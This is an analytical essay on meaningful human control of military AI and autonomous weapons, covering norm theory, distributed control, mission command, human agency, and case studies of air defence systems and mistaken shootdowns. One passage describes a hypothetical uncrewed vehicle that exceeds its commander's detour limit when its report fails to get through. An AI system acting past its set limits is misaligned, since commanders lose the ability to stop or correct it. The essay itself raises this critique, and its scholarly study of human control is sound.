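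Such expectations must be held by a group of people. Sociologists call people who do the same kind of work, learn it from one another and develop a common sense of how to do it well a "community of practice". Bode brought the concept into this debate in a 2024 article, *Emergent Normativity*. It helps to explain how an unwritten standard can persist, as when new radar operators learn it from experienced ones. *Normativity in practice* (Gadinger and Niemann 2025), a study of global protests, similarly makes learning central. The concept also suggests a reason to doubt that there is one norm of human control, since missile engineers, air defence crews, target analysts and diplomats learn their work from different people and could each have a different idea of how much control is enough. Bode and Huelss cite the 2024 article among works that prefer the term "normative substance", because "norm"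 suggests something more clearly defined than practice usually is.

The verbal process can affect the non-verbal one in several ways. Bode derived four possibilities from the history of arms control, which the 2024 article with Huelss sets out again:

- **Negative acknowledgement.** Delegates point out the harm a practice does. Practitioners may then change it, especially if a binding rule with some means of verification follows.
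- **Positive acknowledgement.** Delegates endorse the practice, and practitioners carry on with more confidence than before.
- **Collision.** A new public standard exists alongside practices that contradict it. Nuclear weapons are the example, with one treaty that tolerates five nuclear powers for the time being and another that prohibits the weapons altogether.
- **Ignorance, which may be wilful.** Delegates do not mention the practice, and it continues.

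Bode found that states at the Geneva talks mostly ignored the weapons already in service. Some distanced themselves from the subject by saying that existing systems have human operators and so fall outside a discussion of autonomous weapons. Others cited existing systems as examples of best practice. Bode concludes that the talks validated the reduced human role in these systems without examining it.

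These three responses differ considerably in strength as evidence of validation. A delegate who praises an air defence system as best practice clearly approves of the way people operate it. Distancing is weaker evidence, but it does imply that having an operator present is enough and that nobody needs to ask what the operator can do. Silence could mean almost anything. A delegation may stay silent because the facts are secret, because its instructions cover only new technology, or because it does not want to give a rival an argument. If silence counts as validation along with praise and distancing, hardly any behaviour short of open criticism could count against the theory. Published critics of Bode have not pressed this objection, but it affects how strongly the Geneva record supports the theory.

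The 2026 talks offer a small test of the scheme. The deleted requirement for human review of AI-identified targets would have been a mild form of negative acknowledgement, since it implied that nobody could take such review for granted. Without that requirement, on Bode's account, armed forces' own routines will determine what human review involves in practice.

Bode (2025) restates the argument in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* and extends it from air defence and loitering munitions to decision-support systems. States have committed themselves to human control in so many declarations that Bode calls it a "soft legal norm", one that also has some basis in binding law. The declarations do not specify what quality of control is required. Patterns of use set that standard, as an implicit social norm. This position is more moderate than the claim that practice creates norms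 by itself, because it holds that diplomats write the commitment to human control and armed forces determine what it requires.

### Why these norms are not customary law

International lawyers also hold that states can make rules by what they do. A rule of customary international law requires a general practice among states and a belief, called *opinio juris*, that the law requires or permits that practice. Without this belief, even a very consistent practice does not create a customary rule. By 1996, no state had used a nuclear weapon in war for fifty years. The International Court of Justice still declined to find a customary ban on their use, because states disagreed about whether the law was a reason for the restraint.

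*Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (Bode 2023) argues that the practices that shape human control fail both tests for customary international law, because they are not uniform and widespread and governments do not consistently state a legal belief about them. The 2018 article adds that only a few states develop the most advanced systems. Secrecy is a further obstacle, because other governments can't object to an operating procedure they have never seen, so their failure to object is not evidence of what the law is.

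Bode therefore separates an international legal order from a wider normative order, which includes understandings that have no legal source. An armed force can give its operators more time than is usual without breaking a rule, and one that gives them very little can't defend itself in court by saying that others do the same. Practice can still affect the law indirectly, because legal terms leave room for interpretation and the people who interpret them know what armed forces currently do. Bode's example is the American argument that a state may strike an armed group on foreign soil if the government there is "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. This argument stretched the right of self-defence and accompanied the use of drones, but did not become a customary rule. Something similar could happen to "feasible" precautions if lawyers come to assume that a feasible check is one that fits into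 the time the software leaves.

### A norm, a habit or a constraint

The officer with 50 recommended targets and an eight-hour shift helps show what the theory has to prove. Suppose reviewers in this unit spend six minutes on an ordinary file. They may do so because the length of the shift constrains them, or out of a habit that nobody has thought about. Six minutes is a norm if they believe that is how long a competent reviewer takes.

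Researchers can distinguish time pressure, habit and a norm only when something changes. If the unit doubles its staff and reviewers then take twelve minutes instead of six, time was the constraint. If they still take six, the cause is habit or a norm. If a newcomer takes twenty minutes and a superior responds that a professional trusts the system, that is good evidence of a norm, because someone has criticised a departure from it. Researchers could look for such evidence in reprimands, excuses, training notes and promotion reports. A gun's reaction speed is much weaker evidence, because a ship's defences have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a navy could accept that constraint with regret.

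Bode and Huelss concede part of this. They distinguish normality, meaning what is typical, from normativity, meaning what people think they ought to do, but describe them as two sides of the same coin and consider it usually infeasible to separate them in an actual case. They also leave open whether every norm involves a sense of obligation. These concessions weaken the theory considerably. Bode's definition of a norm in the other 2023 article includes what people perceive as normal. This makes the claim that practice produces norms close to true by definition, since repeated behaviour will always come to look normal to those who repeat it. The more interesting claim is that people go on to think the behaviour is right, and showing that requires separating normativity from normality. Critics have apparently not put the objection in these terms, though it follows from what Bode and Huelss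 concede.

Commander Jason Highley of the US Navy reviewed the 2022 book by Bode and Huelss for the American Air University. He praised the idea of procedural norms as novel but found the evidence from air defence weak. The book relies on five cases in which air defence systems shot down the wrong aircraft. Highley argues that human error was a root cause in all five, so they reveal little about autonomy and could even support the case for more of it. He also objects that the book leaves out the far more numerous times the systems worked. He denies that these systems are fully autonomous. Aegis, the American naval system, engages only in ways that people have prescribed, its crew can take it out of automatic mode at any moment, and it can show afterwards why it acted as it did.

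The point about successes is a good objection to the book's judgement of how well operators control these weapons, because five accidents can't yield a failure rate and investigators publish far more about disasters than about routine operations. It is a weaker objection to the claim about norms, because a crew can share a low standard of control for years without shooting down an airliner. But that claim also needs evidence from routine operations, where a norm ought to be most visible. The theory does not depend on autonomy. Bode says in the 2025 paper that humans remain involved in all the systems studied, often by authorising each attack, and that speed and complexity reduce the value of their involvement. A crew that can switch Aegis out of automatic mode has formal control, but Highley's description of the machine doesn't show whether they would recognise when to do it.

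### Grounds for criticising a practice

Highley also finds the authors inconsistent because they argue that practice creates norms but then object to the norms it has created, as though procedural norms were less legitimate than negotiated ones. The book criticises "technological solutionism", the hope that better engineering will fix the problems of human control. Highley replies that, by the authors' own reasoning, this hope is also a procedural norm, and that it may reduce errors faster than diplomats can.

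Scholars can describe a norm and still reject it. Historians, for example, can show that duelling was a norm among European gentlemen and still think it was foolish. When Bode says that armed forces regard a reduced human role as appropriate, she is reporting their opinion, not her own. Bode and Huelss criticise such practices by appealing to humanitarian law, the dignity of the people killed, and the public's right to know how its armed forces decide. They describe their work as critical theory, meant to change the world as well as explain it, and they want public debate to continue because exposing a harmful practice is one way to change it.

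An appeal to humanitarian law still settles little if the law is as indeterminate as Bode says it is. Preferring deliberation to practice also needs a defence, which the paper only sketches. Public debate has the advantage of including people whom weapons laboratories exclude. But the deliberation in question takes place among governments that can each veto the result, and the civilians whom the weapons endanger are excluded from both settings. Crews also know things about their systems that delegates do not.

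Bode's description of the quality of human control as "diminished" raises a related difficulty, which Highley does not mention. The word implies a comparison with some earlier level of control. The natural comparison is with an older air defence gun that people aimed by hand, but Horowitz and Scharre compared modern weapons with wartime bombers. Control has declined if it is measured by how much people operate the weapon by hand, but it may have improved in some kinds of attack if it is measured by what the attacker knows about the target. Proponents of the practice account need to specify which measure they mean before anyone can test whether the norm has changed.

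### Whether words could drive practice

Stated positions might also influence practice. Governments make policy, lawyers review new weapons, and engineers design to the specifications they receive. Bode and Huelss accept that armed forces do not act in a normative vacuum. Law existed before the practices, even if it left them a lot of latitude.

The order of events gives the practice account some support. According to Bode, engineers began to build autonomous functions into air defence in the 1960s because existing systems were too slow for low-flying anti-ship missiles. States began to discuss autonomous weapons at the CCW only in 2014, so nothing they said there can have caused those designs. But this order does not show that the designs caused what states said. A government that owns automatic guns has an interest in defending them, and that interest could explain both the purchase and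 the speech without any norm.

The project's own findings complicate the matter further. According to CORDIS, the researchers traced national positions in Geneva to several sources, none of which was the design or operation of weapons. Russia's position owed much to its pursuit of status. China's reflected, ambiguously, the views of various groups in Chinese society, and American diplomats drew on stories about AI from popular culture. These findings are still compatible with Bode's theory if diplomatic positions and operating standards have different causes. But in that case, a diplomat's speech is a poor guide to the standard, and researchers need evidence from the armed forces themselves.

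States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army used them routinely, which counts against any claim that practice always comes before rules. The 2022 book includes these lasers among its four historical cases, along with submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons, which were used well before most of the rules about them existed. The order may depend on how useful a weapon has already become. Many navies rely on automatic defence against missiles, but none had come to rely on blinding lasers when they were banned.

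The Pentagon's 2012 directive would be a cleaner test of whether policy shapes practice or practice shapes policy than anything said in Geneva, because it applies to the people who build and use the weapons. Requirements documents and training syllabuses from before and after 2012 could settle, for at least one country, whether programme offices changed their designs and instructors rewrote their courses because of the directive, or whether its drafters mostly wrote down what programme offices were already doing.

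## Rival accounts: organisation, command, agency and knowledge

The practice account explains how a standard of control could arise among the people who build and use weapons, but not whose control the standard concerns. A strike usually involves dozens of people, some of whom finished their work years earlier, although the phrase "human control" suggests one person and one machine. Some scholars therefore assign control to the whole organisation, and others to the commander who sets limits in advance. Bode and several co-authors now prefer to speak of human agency, while critical scholars ask what idea of a human underlies the debate.

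### Control by an organisation

*Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019) focuses on what people do in a targeting operation rather than on the wording of "meaningful human control". Ekelhof's 2018 post for the ICRC's blog draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners. It follows an F-16 pilot carrying satellite-guided bombs to a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain.

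Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage, the recommended weapons, the aim points and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot then follows the steps air forces call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding the compound means flying to programmed coordinates. Fixing it would normally mean identifying it, but cloud hides the ground, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems and the earlier approval. Tracking a building takes no effort. Because the estimated risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not need to ask permission again. Once the aircraft is in range, a computer suggests the best moment for release, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses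 the law.

Although this is an ordinary mission with a human in the cockpit, it comes close to the button-pressing that Article 36 refused to call control. Ekelhof thinks one could argue either way about the pilot, who knows what the target is and what the bomb should do to it. But the pilot is the wrong person to focus on, because staff decide that the compound is a lawful target before anyone has chosen a weapon. A rule about operators and their weapons doesn't cover that decision. Ekelhof proposes the term "distributed control" for control spread over many people and sometimes over technologies. In a 2020 report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli likewise describe control as spread across planning, legal advice, rules of engagement and approval.

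The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* applies similar reasoning to a hypothetical accident in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants. In this scenario the public asks whether the operator had control, but the article focuses on the designers and on the campaign planner who authorised the weapon to strike in remote areas.

Heather Roff, co-author of the 2016 briefing for diplomats, denies that the early texts were as narrow as this criticism suggests. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff describes human control as all the structures people create to manage the conduct of war. This description reduces the disagreement but does not remove it, because Article 36 did ask for control over individual attacks, and the F-16 pilot carries out such an attack while knowing rather little.

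If everybody in a headquarters shares control, responsibility may be spread so widely that nobody has much of it. Suppose an analyst, a legal adviser and a commander each miss one mistaken target in ten. If they check independently, one mistake in a thousand gets past all three. If the adviser and the commander rely on the analyst's check instead of making their own, one in ten gets through. The paperwork looks the same in both cases, and each of the three can truthfully say that they relied on a competent colleague.

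Defenders of the organisational view can answer that armed forces, unlike most organisations, name an approver for each step. The law also covers more than the person who fires, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This answer is stronger on duties than on guilt, because a criminal court usually has to establish what a particular person knew or intended, and a series of small, reasonable acts of trust may leave nobody guilty. One officer can also be blamed for decisions that were spread across a headquarters. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a process over which they had little influence, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

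### Command and limits set in advance

Under "mission command", which NATO and many Western armies profess, a superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to work out how. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to extend this to machines. They define meaningful human control as supervision by an operator who can see what a system is doing and intervene, and they argue that jamming and the need for speed make such supervision impractical in war. They conclude that a commander should state the purpose, the method and the desired result, set limits, and let the machine act within them. The philosopher Kate Devitt introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a related idea, advance directives modelled on those patients leave for their doctors.

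Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a fictional rescue in which a commander sends an uncrewed vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to surgery. From the three routes the vehicle offers, the commander picks one partly hidden by trees, prioritising concealment over speed. The commander also orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 per cent, which is within its discretion. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision on learning of it later.

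Hepworth and colleagues treat this as the kind of initiative a good subordinate shows, and in a rescue it probably is. But if the machine were an armed drone and the limit were the edge of its search area, it would have crossed that limit at the one moment when nobody could stop it, because it ranked the mission above the limit. A lieutenant knows beforehand that exceeding orders may lead to a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues concede that the mutual trust on which mission command rests cannot exist with a machine. They propose instead that commanders gain confidence in the machine through testing, certification and joint training, and that the military unit be held accountable. That may settle who answers for delegating. An armed version would also need some limits that the machine cannot trade against the commander's other wishes, and the rescue story does not distinguish such limits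 from preferences.

Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, relies on firm limits of this sort to argue that people can have meaningful control of a weapon that nobody can guide or recall after launch, provided they have narrowed what it could do. Some limits are physical. A weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tower block, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Commanders also choose the place and time, and set the conditions for a target match, such as which sensors have to agree and which markings rule out an attack. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so a careful commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines.

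Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", where people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks people need to be in the policy loop only.

This puts Wood at odds with a well-known philosophical account by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who set two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. A system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation ("tracking"), and what it does must be traceable to someone with a proper moral understanding ("tracing"). They doubted that autonomous weapons could meet the tracking condition. Wood replies with the example of a thermostat. Someone who sets an office to 72 degrees Fahrenheit controls its temperature, even though the thermostat has no information about a visiting colleague whom the cold could make ill. If the colleague falls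 ill, the person who set it was careless but did not lack control. Wood argues that the law likewise does not expect weapons to respond to moral reasons, because that is the job of the people who use them.

Limits set in advance can fail because circumstances change after launch. For example, a farmer may go out at midnight to move a digger. The law obliges attackers to call off a strike that turns out to be unlawful, but in this case nobody can find out. Wood points out that a soldier who throws a grenade into a building runs the same kind of risk, and accepts that precautions should increase with distance and delay. The comparison is fair for a delay of seconds or minutes but becomes strained over several hours. At some point, the only adequate precaution would be a person who can call the weapon back.

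Wood also sets a very undemanding standard for control, which is partly how Wood shows that autonomous weapons can meet it. On this view, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control of it and is using it criminally. Wood relies on other rules, such as distinction, to prohibit such conduct. Campaigners, however, added the word "meaningful" because they wanted a standard that reckless conduct would fail.

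Wood is more critical of decision-support systems than of weapons, which reverses the usual ranking in Geneva. A tool is "will-extending" if a person decides what to achieve, understands the tool and uses it to that end, and "will-offloading" if the person merely defers to it. Someone who launches an anti-tank weapon has had to think beforehand about targets, bystanders and terrain, whereas an analyst who opens a recommendation sees the machine's answer first and reasons from there. Wood calls decision-support systems the archetype of will-offloading, but allows that good design and training can prevent it.

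How much thinking people offload seems to depend less on the kind of machine than on whether they form their own judgement first. A commander who accepts the manufacturer's target profile without studying it has offloaded a good deal, while an analyst who writes an assessment before looking at the software's has not. The kind of machine still matters in practice, though. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* attributes the difficulty with decision support more to its use than to its design, because it can produce enough targeting data to change the pace of the whole process. Limits on each strike do not restrict the number of strikes, so advance limits on a program that recommends targets would have to cover how many targets a unit may process in a day as well as what counts as a target.

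### Agency instead of control

Wood insists that machines execute processes and never decide. Bode thinks this view of the machine as a tool overlooks how the machine affects the person using it. In the 2025 policy brief, Bode traces the view to lists that engineers have used since at least the 1970s to show what people and machines each do better. American and British plans for combining soldiers and machines follow the same logic, assigning each the tasks it does best and expecting overall performance to improve. But handing a task to a machine changes the work left to the person. The person has to supervise the machine, and people are poor at staying alert while monitoring automated work.

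People shape the software, and the software in turn shapes what an analyst sees, which usually lacks the context that would explain a person's behaviour. Bode calls the result "distributed agency". It arises as people and machines interact, whereas Ekelhof's distributed control mostly concerns how people divide a decision among themselves. Distributed agency can range from mostly human to mostly machine. Bode suggests that armed forces map where each of their tasks falls in this range, since a shift towards the machine may matter little in sorting data but a great deal in nominating targets.

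Agency can sound vaguer than control, but its proponents have defined it more exactly than most diplomats have defined control. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that Nadibaidze and Bode prepared with Alexander Blanchard and others, describes human agency as a capacity with three parts:

- to understand a system's functions and effects, and reasonably foresee them, in the relevant context
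- to deliberate and decide on suitable actions in time
- to act in a way that can affect the use of the system

A person needs all three conditions. An officer who has an hour for each recommended target but sees only a score cannot meet the first. An officer with a complete file but only thirty seconds may understand the system well and still have no chance to deliberate. Another might spot a mistake but have no way to send the file back, or have a superior who punishes refusals. In a talk to diplomats in Geneva in June, Bode (2026) called this "nominal" control, in which people seem to perform legal and ethical functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to perform them.

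Much of what an officer can understand or change depends on earlier decisions by other people. The toolkit therefore adopts a nine-stage lifecycle from a research group of the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering body. The stage names below come from the toolkit, and the examples describe a hypothetical program that recommends targets.

1. **Before system development.** Officials decide whether they want such a program and what it must never do.
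2. **Research and development.** Engineers choose the data and decide what the program will treat as suspicious.
3. **Procurement and acquisition.** A ministry writes its requirements into a contract, or forgets to.
4. **Testing, evaluation, verification and validation.** Testers measure the errors, in conditions that may or may not resemble the next war.
5. **Education, training and human-system integration.** Instructors teach officers when to doubt the program, and designers decide what the screen shows.
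6. **Political and strategic considerations.** Leaders decide in which conflicts and for what purposes the armed forces may use it.
7. **Operational-level command and control.** A headquarters decides how many people review the recommendations and how fast.
8. **Tactical employment.** An officer acts on a recommendation or rejects it.
9. **Review, reuse or retirement.** Someone examines the results and decides whether to keep the program.

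The stages need not come in this order. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) goes further, arguing that problems such as bias and accountability run through the entire lifecycle. The toolkit therefore advises armed forces to set boundaries early, train people at every stage and keep information moving between stages. In Geneva, Bode asked for written records of how teams use a system, and for channels through which officers can challenge its output, compare it with other intelligence and pass their doubts back to earlier stages. Bode added that none of this works unless the organisation is open to criticism.

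In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, published in *International Affairs*, James Johnson (2026) examines the moral side of agency in strategic decision-making. Software may speed up a crisis just when leaders most need to reflect, and they may trust its output too readily or treat it as though it were a person. Johnson proposes an ethical framework but does not test it on officers. It combines fixed prohibitions and attention to consequences with virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do and from which Johnson adapts the idea of learning from moral exemplars. The practical safeguards include mandatory override mechanisms, context-specific training, and systems that adjust how far users trust the software. An override helps only users who suspect that something is wrong, and those who rely too heavily on the software are unlikely to suspect it, so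 the safeguards would depend mainly on the systems that adjust trust.

A sceptic could object that nine stages and a spectrum make it impossible to tell whether anyone had enough agency, or whether excellent testing can make up for a rushed approval. Talk of machine agency may also give commanders an excuse. Bode answers the second objection by placing agency in the relation between people and machines rather than inside the machine, and by insisting that the law needs human addressees. The proponents are less convincing on the first. Bode and colleagues argue that a high quality of agency cannot depend on the end of the targeting process alone, which implies that good work early on is necessary, but they do not establish when it is sufficient. The toolkit's definition has the same gap, because it sets no minimum for "reasonably foresee" or "in a timely manner".

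### Whose knowledge counts

Organisation, command and agency are different answers to the question of how people should control machines. In *Locating LAWS* (2021), John Williams of Durham University argues that the debate over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) has neglected the earlier question of who counts as a "meaningful human". Without some idea of the answer, he argues, nobody can judge whether control is meaningful. Supporters and opponents of the weapons both assume a rational individual with rights, an archetype that Williams describes as Western, white and male.

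The complaint is about knowledge as well as identity. People in poor and insecure places are the most likely to have these weapons flying above them, and many have already lived under drones. They know a great deal about the effects, but often in forms that lawyers and engineers do not recognise as evidence. Williams describes this exclusion with the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos's image of an "abyssal line". To people on the near side, what those on the far side know does not count as knowledge at all. Those on the far side risk becoming "meaningless humans", with no say in where the weapons are deployed, how they operate or who is accountable for them.

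A drone crew might see armed men gathering at a house where the neighbours know a village council is meeting. Williams wants an air force to do more than use the neighbours' knowledge only as another source of data. The neighbours might also dispute that a distant individual weighing advantage against harm is the right sort of person to judge, or that a tidy record of approvals counts as answering for a death.

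In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl argues that experts in humanitarian law tend to imagine a decision-maker who is rational, free of emotion and in control of the available tools. Technology companies can then present their software as closer to that ideal than any human. Greipl's example is a system that identifies threats by the way people walk. If its training data left out people with disabilities, it may flag a civilian who uses a walking aid. An officer with the same idea of normal movement will probably not notice the mistake.

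One of the article's anonymous reviewers, a long-standing participant in the Geneva talks, raised the objection that delegates discuss control without any prior assumptions about what "human" means. Williams replies that this belief is itself a sign of how closed the debate has become. This reply is unconvincing because it counts a diplomat's denial as evidence for the charge. Williams also makes a better argument, which is that a standard built around a lone operator already assumes a disputed view of what "human" means, since many philosophical traditions hold that one cannot describe a human being apart from a society.

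Williams declines to predict what other kinds of knowledge would change, arguing that experts should follow and learn from the people concerned instead of speaking for them. That position is consistent, but it leaves a treaty drafter with nothing to write until the research exists. Panama and South Africa have pressed for stronger rules in much the same vocabulary as European states. This suggests that the vocabulary has some use outside the West, though it does not refute Williams, who is writing about communities and not governments.

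Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, asks what kind of knowledge the software produces. In a 2025 paper for HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, Bode adopts Suchman's definition of AI as techniques that "extract statistical correlations" from large datasets. On this definition, a program that flags a man as a fighter has detected that his data resemble other people's, and somebody still has to decide whether he is a fighter. In *The Uncontroversial "Thingness" of AI* (2023), Suchman also objects to speaking of AI as a single thing with powers of its own, as both critics and salespeople do. This objection also applies to Bode's phrase "machine agency", even though Bode qualifies it carefully.

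The political theorist Elke Schwarz is more concerned with how these systems affect moral judgement. Williams credits Schwarz with showing how a technocratic, managerial way of handling autonomous weapons stifles political argument about them. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Schwarz and Neil Renic reject the hope that machines will make killing more humane by removing emotion from it. Bode draws on their work to argue that systematic, routine and dehumanising procedures reduce the moral agency of both those who use force and those who suffer it. But armies also killed systematically with typed lists and card indexes. This history supports the claim that calm procedure does not guarantee restraint, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the damage comes from software. A fair test would compare units that do similar work with and without the software.

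One chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) extends meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance, where citizens exercise control by deciding whether to fight with such weapons at all.

### One mistaken strike

The Cove, an Australian Army forum for professional discussion, describes an officer who receives a recommendation at 2.47 in the morning from a model supplied by an allied force. The target is one of seven on a list. Allied intelligence staff whom the officer has never met spent sixteen hours assembling the target's "pattern of life", a record of habits and movements. The software reports a confidence of 0.94, and the officer has ninety seconds to authorise the strike.

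Suppose everyone follows the procedure and the officer approves the strike, but the software is wrong. The strike kills a civilian with an artificial leg, whose walk the model had classed as that of a man carrying a heavy weapon.

An investigator following Ekelhof's approach would focus on the two headquarters rather than the ninety seconds, and would ask who decided that this man was a valid target and whether anyone outside the allied cell checked. The failure may lie between the organisations, if each took the other's approval as the real one. If all seven entries on the list had a score of 0.94, the scores were accurate and the errors were independent, the chance that the whole list was correct would be 0.94 to the power of seven, or about 65 per cent. Either somebody accepted a roughly one-in-three chance that at least one name was wrong or nobody calculated it, and the officer could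 not have fixed either problem at 2.47.

Hepworth and colleagues would look at the commander's instructions. Perhaps the orders did not state how certain an identification had to be, or what should happen when time ran out. An order to refuse by default might have saved the man. Wood would ask whether the officer had formed a judgement or merely deferred to the software. With ninety seconds and a file compiled by strangers, the officer probably deferred, in which case the officer's will played little part in the strike. Wood could consistently add that a commander who launches a weapon that cannot be recalled at a well-studied tank park has more control than this officer had, even though the officer approved the strike.

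On the agency account, the officer meets at most one of the three conditions. The officer could have refused, but nobody had explained that the model misreads unusual walks, and ninety seconds left little time to deliberate. An investigator would then work back through the lifecycle to the engineers whose data contained few people with disabilities, the testers who did not measure the gap, and the agreement between the allies, which may not have required anyone to share test results.

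Williams would look for the failure in the idea of a normal walk and in a process that excluded the neighbours, who could easily have explained the man's limp. Suchman's definition suggests a related mistake, since staff mistook a resemblance between data for the identification of a person. For Schwarz, a list of seven people to get through before the end of a shift is already part of the failure.

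These diagnoses imply different remedies. Giving the officer an hour would help on the agency account. On Wood's account, it would help only if the officer used the hour to reach an independent view. On Ekelhof's, it might matter less than a second, independent check of the target two days earlier. Williams would expect little from it, because another hour with the same data would still leave out the neighbours. All four diagnoses would still apply if the man had been a fighter, although nobody would then have opened an inquiry.

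## Catalogues of weapons in service: air defence systems and loitering munitions

Whether people control a weapon depends partly on what its operators can see and do, which armed forces rarely disclose. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, a scholar of American security policy, tried to infer this from public information about weapons already in service. Their two studies provide much of the evidence for the practice account's claim that a reduced human role has become normal.

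### Twenty-eight air defence systems

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons, the last line of defence for a ship or base. Another eleven protect a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles.

A team at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, had already coded 56 air defence systems, and Heather Roff had scored 284 weapons of many kinds on 18 autonomous capabilities. Bode and Watts instead describe each system under nine headings, including its users, upgrades and automated functions. They drew on manufacturers' marketing, ministry press releases, think-tank reports, the defence press and earlier databases. Description suits this subject because companies use "autonomous" to mean different things, sometimes only that a battery can work without the rest of the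 network. But it provides no score for comparing systems, and it is harder to check whether another researcher using the same sources would have written the same entry.

Two figures roughly indicate how much a person can do. One is the number of targets a system can track or engage at once. The other is its response time in automatic mode, from detecting a target to engaging it. For five of the close-in weapons, including the French Crotale and the Dutch Goalkeeper, the response time is reportedly about six seconds. The Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once.

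Air defence systems generally have a manual mode, in which the operator authorises each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires within limits set by people unless the operator aborts. Bode and Watts argue that speed reduces the difference between the two modes. An approval that must be given within seconds works much like a time-limited veto, so step three of Sharkey's ladder becomes step four.

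Nobody can deliberate in six seconds, but that figure describes the system at its fastest, and crews may seldom use automatic mode. How often they do depends on the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may fire), which are often secret and change with the situation. Bode and Watts acknowledge this and advise readers to treat their entries as indicative.

They see a general trend towards less human control as successive upgrades automate more tasks. But one upgrade they describe, an infrared camera on the Crotale, increased human control. According to its manufacturer, radar shows the operator only that something is there, while the camera shows whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. A list of upgrades can't establish which effect is larger.

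### Five aircraft shot down by mistake

Because the catalogue contains little about crews, Bode and Watts also studied four systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft.

| Incident | System | Deaths | Time to decide | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis (US) | 290 | About four minutes | The captain decided to fire |
| British Tornado and US Navy F-18, Iraq, 2003 | Patriot (US) | 3 | About one minute for the Tornado | Automatic, with a crew supervising |
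| Malaysia Airlines MH17, Ukraine, 2014 | Buk (Russian-made) | 298 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ukraine International PS752, Iran, 2020 | Tor-M1 (Russian-made) | 176 | About ten seconds | Probably manual |

They found three main problems. First, operators lose situational awareness, meaning their grasp of what is around them, what it signifies and what will happen next. Operators who used to track aircraft now watch a machine do it, and they have too little to do for hours and then suddenly too much. Second, the systems are so complex that operators do not understand how they classify targets or when they are likely to be wrong. Third, operators may have only seconds to decide.

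The Patriot errors are the best documented example. The software classifies objects on the radar by how they fly, and the Tornado met its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery received no reply to an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and the crew fired. The British inquiry found that the criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have. The challenge system had often performed badly in training, and a Pentagon advisory board was "puzzled" that this had never been properly fixed. Crews did not know enough about these weaknesses to overrule the machine. The Army had also reduced their training because it trusted the automatic mode, and the officer who decided to fire was a 22-year-old just out of training.

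Huelss treated the Tornado case as evidence that a low standard of control had become acceptable, but left open what the Army taught later crews. Bode and Watts, relying on John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, report that training became slightly longer but not substantially different. The Army also began to require specific authorisation from air force controllers before a battery could fire, which Hawley says "took Patriot out of the fight" because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly. The Army therefore adopted a much stricter rule about who could order a launch, rather than simply accepting the old level of control, but did far less to improve the crews' judgement.

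The two later airliner cases are weaker evidence about automation. The Buk launcher that destroyed MH17 was apparently operating without the command and radar vehicles that normally accompany it. Its crew probably mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport, and it is uncertain how much of the process was automatic. This may be mainly a case of people using a weapon without the equipment needed to identify its target.

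PS752 took off from Tehran hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops, when Iranian air defences were on the highest alert. On the evidence available in early 2021, the Tor's crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic and tried to contact their superiors but could not. An Iranian commander said they had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts note that an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have classified it as one, which suggests that the system was in manual mode. If so, the crew misidentified the airliner themselves, with little time and information, rather than accepting an error by the software.

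### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz while fighting Iranian gunboats. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter and received no answer to their warnings. It had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, whose captain had watched it approach and held fire. The navy had since given captains more freedom to shoot.

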